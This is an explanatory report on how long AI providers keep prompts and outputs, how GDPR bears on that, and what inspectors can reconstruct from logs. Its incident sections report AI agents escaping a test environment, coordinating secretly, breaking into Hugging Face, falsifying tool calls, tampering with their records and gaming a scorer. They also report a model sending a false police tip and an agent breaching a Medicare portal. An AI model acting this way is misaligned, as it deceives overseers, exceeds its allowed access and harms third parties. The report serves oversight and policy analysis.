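# Data retention limits, privacy law and the scarcity of AI usage logs

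## What an AI usage log contains and what an inspector could learn from it

An AI usage log is a stored record of requests to an AI model. It can hold the content of requests (prompts, outputs and any calls the model makes to other software), metadata (other data about a request, such as the account, time and model version), or both. Companies keep these logs to bill customers, trace faults and catch abuse. A regulator, a court or the monitoring body of a future treaty may need to know how people used a model after its release, and the log is usually the best evidence of this and sometimes the only evidence.

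AI companies delete many usage records within weeks, and under some contracts they never store them. Some systems encrypt requests so that the company running the model cannot read them, and some people run models on their own machines, where no company sees the requests. Privacy law often favours deletion, but other laws and some court orders require companies to keep the records they have.

Inference means running a trained model to produce an answer, as opposed to training, which produces the model. Most business use of inference goes through an API (application programming interface), which lets one organisation's software send requests to another's. In this report, the provider is the company that runs the model and answers the requests, and the customer is the organisation that buys access, often on behalf of its own users. An inspector is an outside body entitled to check whether providers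 and customers are following an agreement or a law on AI use.

### One request, from arrival to answer

An insurer might build a claims assistant on a provider's model. A claims handler pastes in a policyholder's letter and asks whether the policy covers the damage. The insurer's software sends the letter and the question to the provider with a secret key that identifies the insurer's account. The provider can record the account, the time the request arrived and the model version requested. But thousands of employees can share one key, and then only the insurer's own records connect the request with a person.

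The prompt is usually longer than what the handler typed. It includes the insurer's standing instructions to the model, the letter and any attached files. It often includes the earlier conversation too, because many APIs keep no memory between turns and the software has to resend the history each time. A single request logged late in a conversation can therefore contain nearly all of it.

The provider's software splits this text into tokens, fragments that average about four characters in English, and counts them. A classifier, typically a smaller model trained to recognise particular kinds of misuse, may score the prompt and later the output, and each score becomes a separate record. While processing the prompt, the main model computes large arrays of intermediate numbers called key/value tensors. The provider may cache these so that another request with the same opening runs faster. According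 to OpenAI's *Your data*, its reference page on API storage, encrypted tensors may stay for up to 24 hours on the machine whose GPUs (the chips that run most large models) produced them.

To answer the question about cover, the model needs to see the insurance policy. It issues a tool call, a structured instruction that asks the insurer's software to look up a policy number, and the software returns the result as further input. Tool calls can be the most informative part of the record for an inspector because they show where a model's output led to an action, such as a database query, a purchase or a command on somebody's server. They also spread the record across different systems. When the tool runs on a third party's server, the data OpenAI sends there is subject to that party's retention policy. When the model runs code in a container (a temporary, isolated computing environment) on OpenAI's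 machines, the files inside disappear once the container expires.

The output then goes back to the insurer, and the provider adds a billing entry based on the input and output tokens.

OpenAI separates these records into several categories. Abuse monitoring logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. Application state is the data a feature must store to work, such as a saved conversation. System data covers accounts, usage statistics and billing, and contains no customer content. A customer can have its content stored in a chosen region, but OpenAI may hold system data elsewhere. An inspector with legal powers in one country could therefore find the conversations there and the account records needed to interpret them in another.

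### The inspector's three questions

An inspector may ask whether a known event involved the model, whether any prohibited use occurred, and whether the record is complete. The log must meet very different requirements for the inspector to answer each question.

The known-event question is the least demanding. After a fraud or break-in, investigators search the log for traces they already hold, such as a text, a time, a network address or a stolen password. Account and time narrow the search, and a matching output or tool call can settle the question. A handful of records is enough if they still exist when investigators look. Metadata alone seldom supports more than suspicion, because it can show that an account was active in the relevant hour but not what the user asked for. Finding no match is weaker evidence than finding one, because the culprit may have used another model or account,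 or the provider may have deleted the entry.

An inspector checking for prohibited use has no trace to start from. To find out whether anyone used the model for something the rule forbids at any time in the period, the inspector needs either the content of every request or classifier results for every request. The inspector also needs the account and time fields that link requests to each other. Some serious risks may become visible only across multiple interactions, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), which introduces safety checks for contracts under which the provider stores no prompts or outputs (zero data retention, or ZDR). Classifier results are a much smaller and less intrusive record than the conversations behind them. But an inspector who has only the results depends on what the classifier could recognise at the time, and once the provider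 has deleted the content, nobody can run a better classifier over it.

An inspector cannot establish from the log alone that it is complete, because reading it reveals nothing about requests that were never recorded. The inspector has to look for other evidence, such as token totals that match invoices or hours of chip time that match the work the provider says it did.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between declared and undeclared uses of computing power. A declared use is one that the operator has reported, preferably by a method that protects confidential details. For declared uses, a verifier has to confirm that the models and outputs were produced as claimed, and that the declared models, data and code have the properties the rule requires. "Data" includes the prompts and outputs of a deployed model, so a usage log handed to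 an inspector is one form of declaration. For undeclared uses, the verifier has to confirm that all the capacity of known data centres is accounted for, and that nobody has hidden data centres or large dispersed collections of chips. Searching a log for a known event or a prohibited use examines only declared use, whereas completeness depends on whether there was also undeclared use.

Baker and colleagues point out that a scheme of this sort is only as strong as its weakest part. If the chances of catching a violation at the four points are *p*₁ to *p*₄, the overall chance of detection is about min(*p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃, *p*₄), because a violator who wants to avoid detection will cheat where the chance is lowest. This leaves aside small violations spread over several points. If an inspector would catch 95 per cent of forbidden uses in the declared log but only 10 per cent of undeclared ones, the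 overall chance is about 10 per cent, and further work on the log hardly changes it.

Small violations may also be hard to detect. Baker and colleagues deal with computing on the order of thousands of high-end chips over several months, and they warn that methods based on sampling and approximation may not reliably distinguish small violations from statistical noise. A fraud campaign or an attack on one company can need far less computing. Compute accounting, in which a verifier adds up what the chips did and looks for a shortfall, may therefore show that no large block of work is missing but still miss the few requests an inspector cares about. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, add that a verifier has to know about every running copy of a model to monitor inference properly. They suggest security strong enough to keep the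 model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) inside a data centre, combined with close monitoring of that data centre. This would not work for a model whose weights are already public.

### What detailed records allowed investigators to rebuild

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is a good test of how much an inspector can learn from a detailed log. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, issuing tool calls and acting on the results.) OpenAI then gave three outside researchers access to its records, two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk,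 Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the records they received and what they concluded from them.

They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent run's actions and raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. They also had a dump of more than 70,000 messages and files from the improvised message board the agents had used to communicate. This was far too much for three people to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, for most of the analysis. They could not query the other, an unreleased research model. OpenAI set the period under study, 26 June to 13 July, and kept the right to redact non-public information.

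Wijk and colleagues worked out from this material that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had used the message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They dated the board's first message to the evening of 8 July and charted the traffic hour by hour from then on. They identified one agent as a major coordinator and estimated that it had issued about a tenth of all work assignments during its active periods. They also found that the agents seemed less interested in stealing the test's answers than in learning how it was scored so that they could cheat on it. Metadata might have been enough to establish the counts and timings, but they inferred the motive from the content, above all the chains of thought.

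The records therefore worked very well for investigating a known event. They even made it possible to roughly divide responsibility between the models. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) attributed about 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to the research model.

Searching the whole set for a type of behaviour worked less well. The investigators ran a classifier over every transcript to find agents interested in tampering with their own records. It put the share at 20 per cent or more, while earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50 per cent. Another search looked for transcripts in which an agent had actually falsified a tool call, so that the record showed one command while a different one ran. It flagged 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, but missed several cases that the investigators knew of from elsewhere. An inspector with the prohibited-use question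 would have the same problem, because even with the full text, the answer would depend on the definition of the offence and the quality of the search tool.

The transcripts were weakest on completeness, and many lacked a small part of the agents' activity. When a container reset, it wiped the recent history from the transcript. A large group of runs stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators never found out why. The falsified tool calls they noticed were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. The agents tampered to fool the automated scorer, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, whereas a customer with something to hide from an inspector would presumably try harder to do so.

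The investigators also depended on OpenAI for the data, which came in instalments. Until the third visit, they thought an agent's name that kept appearing on the message board referred to a phase of some project. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, quote Greenblatt as saying that the team's understanding of events "shifted greatly" once the fuller dataset arrived. Jackson and Ford object that the company under investigation chose the investigators and decided what they saw. Wijk and colleagues call OpenAI very forthcoming and say they verified that the final datasets contained the vast majority of the relevant activity. Both accounts can be right. OpenAI cooperated and produced a nearly complete record for the period it had defined, but the investigators had no power to look outside that period.

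Logs may also be deleted before an inspector can see them. OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces related activity back to 8 May, but OpenAI did not connect its agents with the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July, 73 days later. The outside team got the fuller dataset on its third visit, which began on 15 August, 33 days after the last day in scope. By default, OpenAI keeps API customers' abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties and for protection against harm. If the agents had been ordinary customers' software and nobody had intervened to preserve the logs, all the abuse monitoring records for the period could have been gone before the third visit began. Another reason the records in this case were unusually rich is that they came from OpenAI's own research runs, so no customer's contract prevented OpenAI from keeping them.

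### Why disk space is not the constraint

Storage costs do not explain why records like these are rare. Scher and Thiergart came to the relevant figure while considering a different problem, how to let a group of 128 GPUs answer text requests while making it useless for large-scale training. Their idea is to restrict the group's connection to the outside so that text can pass but the much bulkier data exchanged in training cannot, and to set such a limit one has to know how much text the group could take in. Scher and Thiergart put the upper estimate at 85 kilobytes of input tokens per second. Storing all of it would require:

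85 KB per second × 86,400 seconds ≈ 7.3 GB per day

7.3 GB per day × 365 days ≈ 2.7 TB per year

An ordinary hard drive holds that much, while the 128 GPUs cost millions of dollars. A provider with 100,000 GPUs has about 780 such groups. Their combined input would be about 2.1 petabytes a year, which would fill about seventy 30-terabyte drives.

The estimate assumes text only and a single model, Llama 3.1 405B, a large model whose weights Meta published in 2024. The actual volume could be higher because newer chips and leaner models can process more text per second, the estimate leaves out outputs and metadata, and images, audio and video take far more storage than text. But the estimate also assumes that the group runs at its limit all year, and storing even ten times as much data would cost little compared with the chips.

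Cached tensors are an exception. For every token, each of Llama 3.1 405B's 126 layers stores a key and a value for each of 8 attention heads, and each key or value contains 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, that is 126 × 2 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, or about half a megabyte for a token whose text takes up around four bytes. Keeping the tensors would multiply the 7.3 GB a day by well over 100,000, to nearly a petabyte. Nobody would archive that much, and an inspector has little need for the tensors, since anyone with the prompt and the same model can compute them again. Re-execution, which means rerunning a logged request to check the record, relies on this.

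Reading the text in logs costs much more than storing it. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 in API credits in six days, mostly to read material that would fit on a small part of one drive. This expense is a reason to search logs selectively, but not to delete them. Logs are scarce mainly because of law, contracts with customers and the way engineers have built the systems. For example, an approved OpenAI customer can keep its prompts and responses out of the abuse monitoring logs by changing a setting for the whole organisation or a single project.

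## How long providers keep prompts and outputs by default

A retention period is the time a company keeps a record before deleting it. Data protection law is one reason companies delete records. In late 2026 the default period for an ordinary API request is up to 30 days at OpenAI and Anthropic and 55 days at Google. Chat apps keep conversations much longer, often until the user deletes them. Amazon and Microsoft, which resell other companies' models, often keep less than the developers do and sometimes keep nothing.

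### Chat apps

ChatGPT and Claude keep consumer conversations until the user deletes them. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, this includes archived chats. A deleted chat disappears from the user's view immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent removal within 30 days, with exceptions for security, legal obligations and chats it has already separated from the account. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the same 30-day period for deleted Claude chats. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* sets automatic deletion after 18 months as the default, which the user can change to 3 months, 36 months or never.

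Providers may therefore hold years of conversations from a user who never deletes them, but only about a month's worth from one who deletes each conversation the same day. OpenAI may also keep a copy of a temporary chat for up to 30 days, but Google keeps temporary Gemini chats, and chats from users who have switched off activity saving, for only 72 hours. After that, an inspector can't obtain the chat from Google unless the company has singled it out for some other reason.

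The longest retention periods for consumer chats apply to records that are harder to link to a person. Google keeps human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals, but disconnects them from the account before sending them to outside reviewers. Anthropic keeps de-identified chats in its training pipelines for up to five years if the user allows training. Anthropic (2025) introduced this longer period together with a choice about training, and it applies only to chats that the user starts or resumes after turning the setting on. An inspector could search de-identified chats for a kind of prohibited use, but would struggle to connect a match to a person unless the text itself contained a name or another clue.

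Employers often decide how long business chats are kept. OpenAI saves ChatGPT Business and Enterprise chats indefinitely by default, but the owner of an Enterprise workspace can set a limit of 90 days or more. Anthropic keeps chats in Claude for Work and Claude for Enterprise until the user deletes them, and then for up to 30 days more, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. In the Gemini app for Workspace, its office software, Google (2025) keeps conversations for 18 months by default, or for 72 hours if the organisation turns conversation history off. Workspace administrators can also choose other periods or keep conversations indefinitely.

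Some business records are kept even longer. Anthropic's Compliance API lets a business customer retrieve records of its own organisation's use. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the API's activity feed goes back six years. Transcripts of sessions on employees' own machines, in apps such as the programming tool Claude Code, are also kept for six years unless the organisation has set a different limit. An inspector looking into an employee's conduct may do better to start with the employer than with the model's developer.

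### API requests and flagged content

By default, providers keep records of API traffic for less time than records from their other main products, although API traffic includes most of the automated use an inspector might worry about. Google keeps prompts, accompanying context and outputs from its Gemini developer API for 55 days to detect violations of its rules, according to Google's *Abuse monitoring*. OpenAI keeps its abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days.

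Anthropic's descriptions of data retention for its API are not entirely consistent. Its article for organisations commits to deleting inputs and outputs within 30 days, while its technical documentation says conversation content is not retained by default, except for its most capable models, which require 30 days' retention. The 30-day figure is probably right for customers without a special contract. The technical documentation also labels 30-day retention as the standard setting. And when Anthropic introduced the rule for its most capable models in June 2026, its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* told customers without zero-retention arrangements that nothing would change for them. Because 30 days is a maximum, an inspector cannot count on finding a request from four weeks ago.

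Anthropic has separate retention periods for flagged content. If its classifiers mark a conversation as a violation of its usage policy, it may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. It also keeps data attached to user feedback, such as a thumbs-down or a bug report, for five years. OpenAI gives no fixed period for suspicious API content, only its general exceptions for legal duties and protection against harm.

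After the first month, most of what remains of Anthropic's API log is whatever the classifiers flagged at the time. An inspector can use these records to see how the company handled the violations it noticed, but they are a poor basis for estimating how much misuse there was, because Anthropic deletes the missed cases on schedule. Between the second and seventh years, the classifier score may be all that is left, with no text to check it against.

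### The same model through different sellers

A customer can often buy access to the same model from its developer or through a cloud company. When the customer buys through a cloud company, that company usually runs the model and keeps any logs, so an inspector who asks only the developer may find none.

Which requests to OpenAI's models are kept depends on the service a customer uses to reach them. OpenAI logs requests to its own API for up to 30 days. According to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, Google Cloud also logs all prompts and responses for OpenAI's flagship models for up to 30 days by default, in storage that Google owns in the United States. Amazon Web Services (AWS) keeps only the requests that its classifiers flag, again for up to 30 days. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, this rule applies to every OpenAI model on Bedrock,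 its model-hosting service, except those with public weights.

When Microsoft detects signs of abuse on Foundry, its equivalent service, it may store a sample of the customer's prompts and outputs for human reviewers, but its documentation gives no number of days. *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (Simon, 2025), a question on Microsoft's support forum, quotes a September 2024 version under which Microsoft stored all prompts and generated content for up to 30 days. Simon could no longer find that figure and asked whether the policy still applied. The current arrangement seems to leave an inspector with much less than the earlier one did, since Microsoft's automated review does not store the text it examines.

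The differences are as large for other developers' models. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps nothing from requests to Claude Opus 4.8, whatever retention setting the customer chooses. Anthropic may keep the same requests for up to 30 days if they come through its own API. For Claude Fable models, AWS keeps all prompts and outputs for up to 30 days but does not share them with Anthropic. Google's own models are subject to the 55-day log on the Gemini API, but on Google Cloud, Google normally logs prompts only after a classifier has found something suspicious, and then keeps them for up to 90 days. Customers who have signed a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt from this logging by default.

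The table gives the main periods. It leaves out special contracts and legal duties to keep records for longer.

| Type of use | Company and product | Ordinary prompts and outputs | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | OpenAI: ChatGPT | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Temporary chats: up to 30 days |
| Consumer chat | Anthropic: Claude | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Training allowed: up to 5 years, de-identified. Flagged: text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 years |
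| Consumer chat | Google: Gemini | 18 months; user can change this | Human-reviewed chats: up to 3 years. Temporary chats: 72 hours |
| Business chat | OpenAI: ChatGPT Business, Enterprise | Until the user deletes the chat | Enterprise owners can set a limit of at least 90 days |
| Business chat | Anthropic: Claude for Work, Enterprise | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Flagged: text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 years |
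| Business chat | Google: Gemini in Workspace | 18 months; administrator can change this | History off: 72 hours |
| API | OpenAI | Up to 30 days | Longer if needed to prevent harm |
| API | Anthropic | Up to 30 days | Flagged: text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 years |
| API | Google: Gemini API | 55 days | None listed |
| Cloud platform | Google: most of its own models | Not logged | Flagged prompts: up to 90 days |
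| Cloud platform | Google: OpenAI flagship models, Claude Fable and Mythos | Up to 30 days | Approved customers can opt out of logging for some models |
| Cloud platform | AWS: OpenAI models with non-public weights | Not logged | Flagged requests: up to 30 days |
| Cloud platform | AWS: Claude Fable | Up to 30 days | Approved customers: nothing kept |
| Cloud platform | Microsoft: models it runs itself | Not logged | Sample of suspect requests: no period given |

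### Files, batches and agent sessions

These periods do not cover application state, such as saved files and conversations, which has its own retention periods. In one day, the insurer with the claims assistant might send ordinary questions, upload policy documents, submit a batch of old claims for overnight processing, and have an agent work through one complicated case.

If the insurer uses OpenAI, the ordinary questions may be deleted after a month, but OpenAI keeps the documents, the batch and the agent's stored data until the insurer deletes them. Anthropic keeps the batch for 29 days and the files from any code the model ran for up to 30. It keeps agent transcripts until the insurer deletes them, and documents until the insurer deletes them or they reach an expiry date the insurer has chosen. Six months later, an inspector could read the agent's whole session and the policy documents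 but might find no record of the questions staff asked about them.

Stored records in Google's newer interface for developers, the Interactions API, include the user's input, the model's thoughts, and its tool calls and their results. Google keeps these records for 55 days for paying customers and one day on the free tier. Some Google Cloud features have shorter retention periods. Google keeps sessions of its Deep Research agent for seven days. It stores a model's Google Search queries for up to three days and does not link them to a customer.

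Agent sessions record actions as well as text, so it helps that two of the three developers keep them until the customer deletes them, though the customer can do so at any time. OpenAI has a partial safeguard, because it keeps the abuse monitoring log for agents and files for up to 30 days even if the stored copy is deleted. Stored conversations may lack this protection, because OpenAI lists both their application state and their abuse monitoring record as lasting "until deleted", which suggests that one deletion could remove both.

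For a few kinds of request, the provider stores no content at all. For example, OpenAI keeps no abuse monitoring logs or application state for audio transcription and translation. If someone transcribed thousands of stolen phone recordings, OpenAI's default records would contain account and billing data but nothing that was said in the recordings.

Google has recently moved towards keeping more data. Besides its abuse monitoring logs, it offers developers their own log, which records each call from request to response. According to Google's *Data logging and sharing*, this log is now on by default for the Interactions API, and for the older interface in projects created on or after 26 October 2026. Google keeps entries for 55 days by default, and the developer can shorten this to 7, 14 or 28 days or switch the log off. Developers can also copy entries into a dataset with no set end date.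 A customer that wanted to cooperate with an inspector could use such a dataset to save entries from the relevant weeks.

### How much of a campaign survives

Suppose a provider deletes each record after *R* days until it chooses to stop or a court issues a preservation order, which forbids deleting possible evidence. Suppose also that a fraud campaign lasted *L* days and ended *T* days before the deletions stopped.

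On the day deletion stops, every surviving record is at most *R* days old. The campaign's records are between *T* and *T* + *L* days old, so the survivors are those aged between *T* and *R*. They cover *R* − *T* days, although the figure cannot fall below zero or exceed the length of the campaign. If the culprits sent about the same number of requests each day, the surviving share is:

share = min(1, max(0, (*R* − *T*) / *L*))

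For a 60-day campaign that ended 20 days before deletion stopped, a 30-day retention period gives (30 − 20) / 60, or one sixth. Other values of *R* and *T* give very different results for the same campaign:

| Retention period | *T* = 0 | *T* = 20 | *T* = 45 | *T* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| 55 days | 92% | 58% | 17% | 0% |
| 90 days | 100% | 100% | 75% | 50% |
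| 2 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When only part of a campaign's record survives, one more day of retention saves as much as stopping deletion one day sooner. Extending retention from 30 to 55 days therefore saves as much as stopping deletion 25 days sooner. To keep records of the whole campaign, the provider must retain them for at least *L* + *T*, which is 80 days in the first example. The record of an event that lasted only a few minutes will almost always survive in full if *T* is shorter than *R* and be lost entirely otherwise.

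The surviving sixth always covers the end of the campaign. Records from the first weeks, when the culprits set up accounts and tried out methods, disappear first, and an investigator may need them to find out who was involved. The formula may also overstate how much survives, because "up to 30 days" allows providers to delete sooner.

Longer retention of flagged content raises the share of a campaign's requests that the provider still has. If classifiers flagged a fraction *f* of the requests, spread evenly over the campaign, and the provider still has all of those, the share becomes *f* + (1 − *f*) × the original share. With one request in ten flagged, a share of one sixth rises to one quarter. If the classifiers flagged none of the requests, the longer retention period adds nothing.

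### How long detection takes

An incident from 2026 gives an idea of how large *T* can be. In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic found it about two months later and disclosed it in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reported that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". If an ordinary API customer's software had sent the tip, a retention period of 30 or 55 days would probably have left no record of the request by the time anyone looked, while a 90-day period would have preserved it.

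The other case took longer to reach the authorities. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The delay was between 63 and 121 days, depending on the exact dates. Even 63 days is longer than any of the three developers keeps API logs by default.

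The Medicare figure measures the delay before notification, however, and OpenAI may have detected the breach well before it told the government. A provider that saves its records as soon as it notices something wrong loses no evidence by reporting late, but the government can't stop a deletion until it knows about the breach. If a provider notices a breach after 20 days and reports it after 90, a 30-day log survives only if the provider chose to save it. Requiring providers to preserve records as soon as they detect a breach would therefore protect evidence better than a notification deadline alone, as long as they complied.

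If the 30-day retention period for customers had applied (*R* = 30), investigators would have lost most of the records of the Hugging Face incident because of late detection. The first related activity came 66 days before the end of the period that the outside team studied (*L* = 66), and OpenAI connected the activity to its own agents a week after that period ended (*T* = 7). If the activity had been spread evenly, a freeze on 20 July would have preserved about 35 per cent of the records. Records of the attack itself would have survived, but those from the first six weeks would have been lost.

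All three incidents came from the developers' own evaluations or internal use, where customer retention periods do not necessarily apply. Detection times may also differ for customers. Abuse monitoring might catch a customer sooner than a company notices a fault in its own tests, but a customer who breaks the rules on purpose has more reason to hide it. The published cases probably overstate the typical delay, because incidents that a company catches within a day or two seldom make the news.

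## What data protection law says about keeping conversations

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, sets no fixed time limit for keeping AI conversations or any other records. A company that keeps personal data must have a purpose, show that the purpose requires the data, and delete the data once the purpose no longer requires it. These duties also apply to companies outside the EU that offer services to people there, including the large American providers. The GDPR does not impose a general ban on keeping AI logs, despite frequent claims that it does, but it comes close to banning some, especially those full of health information.

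### Why a prompt log is usually personal data

Article 4 defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A person is identifiable if somebody could single them out indirectly, for example through an account number or an online identifier. A consumer chat log tied to an email address clearly meets the definition, and so do the times and token counts in the same account's metadata. A monthly total for all users is not personal data.

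Business logs are less obviously personal data, because the provider may see only a company's secret key. But the data may be about someone other than the user. When the insurer's claims handler pastes in a policyholder's letter, the log contains the policyholder's name, address and account of the damage, and perhaps the names of neighbours and witnesses. None of these people has any dealings with the provider, and most will never learn that it holds their data.

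Article 9 of the GDPR sets stricter rules for special categories of data, which include health, sex life, religious belief, political opinions and trade union membership. It forbids processing such data unless an exception from a closed list applies, such as explicit consent. People ask chatbots about symptoms, marriages and faith, so any large log will contain sensitive data that the provider can't easily separate from the rest. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time, one sensitive item puts the whole set under the ban. Users also can't consent on behalf of other people they mention, such as a sister with depression, and the GDPR doesn't neatly resolve this problem.

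### How a keeper justifies a period

Article 5 contains the principles that matter most for retention. Under purpose limitation, a company may collect data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes and may not reuse it in ways incompatible with them. Under data minimisation, it may collect only the data those purposes require. Under storage limitation, it may keep data in a form that identifies people "for no longer than is necessary", with limited exceptions for research, statistics and archiving in the public interest. The company must also be able to show that it follows these principles, and Article 13 requires it to tell people the retention period or how it decides on one.

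A single log can therefore need several retention periods. Billing requires the token count until the invoice is settled and the accounts are closed, but never the prompt. Tracing a fault may require the prompt for a few days. Abuse monitoring may justify keeping both for longer. A provider that keeps everything for as long as its longest purpose lasts would have difficulty complying with the data minimisation principle.

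The Court of Justice applied storage limitation to a leftover copy of data in a 2022 case about Digi, a Hungarian internet and television company. After a server fault, Digi copied customer data into a test database. It corrected the fault but kept the copy for more than a year, until an ethical hacker got into it. The Court accepted that making the copy could be compatible with the purpose for which Digi had collected the data, but held that keeping it after the tests and corrections were finished was a breach. Engineers who save a month of prompts to investigate a bug and then forget to delete them are in much the same position.

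For abuse monitoring, a provider could use its own past investigations to justify how long it keeps records. Suppose that, in 200 investigations, staff needed only records from the previous 30 days in 150, records between 30 and 90 days old in 40, and older records in 10. Extending retention from 30 to 90 days triples the size of the log and helps in a fifth of investigations, which is a reasonable argument for the longer period. Extending it from 90 days to a year quadruples the log and helps in at most 5 per cent. To justify keeping records for a year, the provider would need to show that those ten investigations were unusually serious, or that it couldn't get the same benefit by keeping only the records of suspicious accounts.

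These statistics are biased, though. A provider that deletes records after 30 days can't count the investigations that never started because the records were gone. Its history will make a short retention period look sufficient, and a regulator who relies on that history may approve a period too short for the purpose.

European regulators have given little guidance on how long chatbot providers should keep conversations. The best-known decision, by Italy's data protection authority against OpenAI in December 2024, concerned the legal ground for training ChatGPT, transparency, an unreported data breach and missing age checks, so it is not a precedent for a retention period of 30 days, 55 days or any other length. OpenAI challenged the decision in court.

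### Abuse monitoring and the right to erasure

A company also needs one of the six legal grounds in Article 6. For abuse monitoring, it usually relies on legitimate interests under Article 6(1)(f), which doesn't require consent. The company must name a lawful interest, show that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and weigh the interest against the rights of the people concerned.

The first step is easy to meet here. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, accepted in *Opinion 28/2024* (2024) that improving the detection of threats to an information system and developing a chatbot that assists users can both be legitimate interests. Necessity is harder to show, because if a classifier can check a request and then discard it, the provider has to explain why it also stores the text. It can point to attacks spread over many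 requests, the need for a human to check the classifier's mistakes, and the chance of running a better classifier later. The last reason is the weakest, because it would justify keeping everything indefinitely. In the balancing step, short retention periods, tight limits on staff access and codes in place of account names count in the provider's favour.

Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased, but only on certain grounds. For a log kept under legitimate interests, the two most important grounds are that the company no longer needs the data, or that the person has objected to the processing and the company has no overriding reason to continue.

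A fraudster who asks a provider to erase the evidence would probably fail, because the provider still needs the records for an investigation and can show compelling grounds that override an objection to their use. Article 17 also exempts data needed to establish, exercise or defend legal claims, and data that EU or national law requires the company to keep. An ordinary user with an unflagged chat has a much better case, since the provider would struggle to name a compelling reason for keeping that conversation. The company must act without undue delay and normally has a month to report what it has done. If it keeps logs for 30 days, the entry will often have expired by the time the reply is due.

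### A hospital and its provider

When a public hospital in the EU uses a model through an API to summarise patients' notes before discharge, the hospital is the controller because it decides why and how to use the notes. The provider is a processor because it handles them on the hospital's behalf. If the provider rents its servers from a cloud company, that company is another processor, and the provider needs the hospital's authorisation to use it.

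Public authorities can't rely on legitimate interests for their official tasks, so a public hospital would probably rely on the ground for tasks in the public interest. It would also need an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR to process health data, and there is one for medical care by people bound to professional secrecy.

Article 28 requires a contract between the two. The provider may process the notes only on the hospital's documented instructions. It must keep them secure, help the hospital answer patients' requests, and submit to audits. When the service ends, it must delete or return the data, whichever the hospital chooses, unless EU or national law requires it to keep a copy. (The EU's AI Act contains some duties to keep logs.)

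The same summary can exist in four places, with different rules for each:

| Copy | Who is the controller | Who deletes it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Summary in the patient's file | Hospital | Hospital, when the period in national medical law ends |
| Hospital's own log of prompts and outputs | Hospital | Hospital, when the period it has justified ends |
| Provider's copy, kept to run the service | Hospital | Provider, as instructed, and at the latest after the service ends |
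| Provider's copy, kept for its own safety purposes | Provider | Provider, when its own justified period ends, if it may keep the copy at all |

A patient who wants the summary erased should ask the hospital. The hospital can refuse to erase it from the medical file if the law requires it to keep that file, but it may have no such grounds for keeping the prompt log. It would then have to delete the log and tell the provider to delete its copy too.

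Only the last row is contested. Suppose the notes describe a poisoning, and a doctor asks how much of the drug would kill an adult. The provider's classifier flags the request, and the provider wants to keep the text for two years, which Anthropic's standard terms allow for flagged content.

The provider could treat the monitoring as part of the service. Article 32 requires both processors and controllers to keep their systems secure, and the hospital could use the contract to instruct the provider to store requests for 30 days and check them for misuse. The provider then remains a processor and can't use the text for anything else, and the hospital must be able to justify the 30 days.

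If the provider instead decides to keep the text, Article 28(10) makes it a controller for that copy. It can probably establish a legitimate interest under Article 6, but Article 9 has no exception for legitimate interests. The exception for medical care hardly fits a software company reviewing misuse. The exception for substantial public interest requires a basis in EU or national law, and the one for legal claims suits an actual dispute better than a general archive. Getting explicit consent from every patient is unrealistic. So on the ordinary reading of these articles, the provider is not allowed to keep readable patient notes for two years for its own purposes.

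The provider can keep much of the metadata, because the hospital's account, the time, the token count and the classifier score usually reveal nothing about a patient. An inspector who came a year later might learn from the provider that the hospital had sent a flagged request, but would have to ask the hospital what the request contained.

### Reasons in the GDPR to keep records

Some of the GDPR's duties are hard to meet without logs. Under Article 33, a controller that suffers a data breach normally has 72 hours to notify the regulator and must state, where possible, roughly how many people and records were affected. If an intruder used a hospital's key to extract patient notes through the model, the hospital could hardly estimate those numbers from invoices. Article 18 also lets a person require a company to keep data it was about to delete, if that person needs it for a legal claim. A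 patient who suspects that a faulty summary led to the wrong treatment could use this right to preserve entries in the hospital's 30-day log, if they asked before the entries were deleted.

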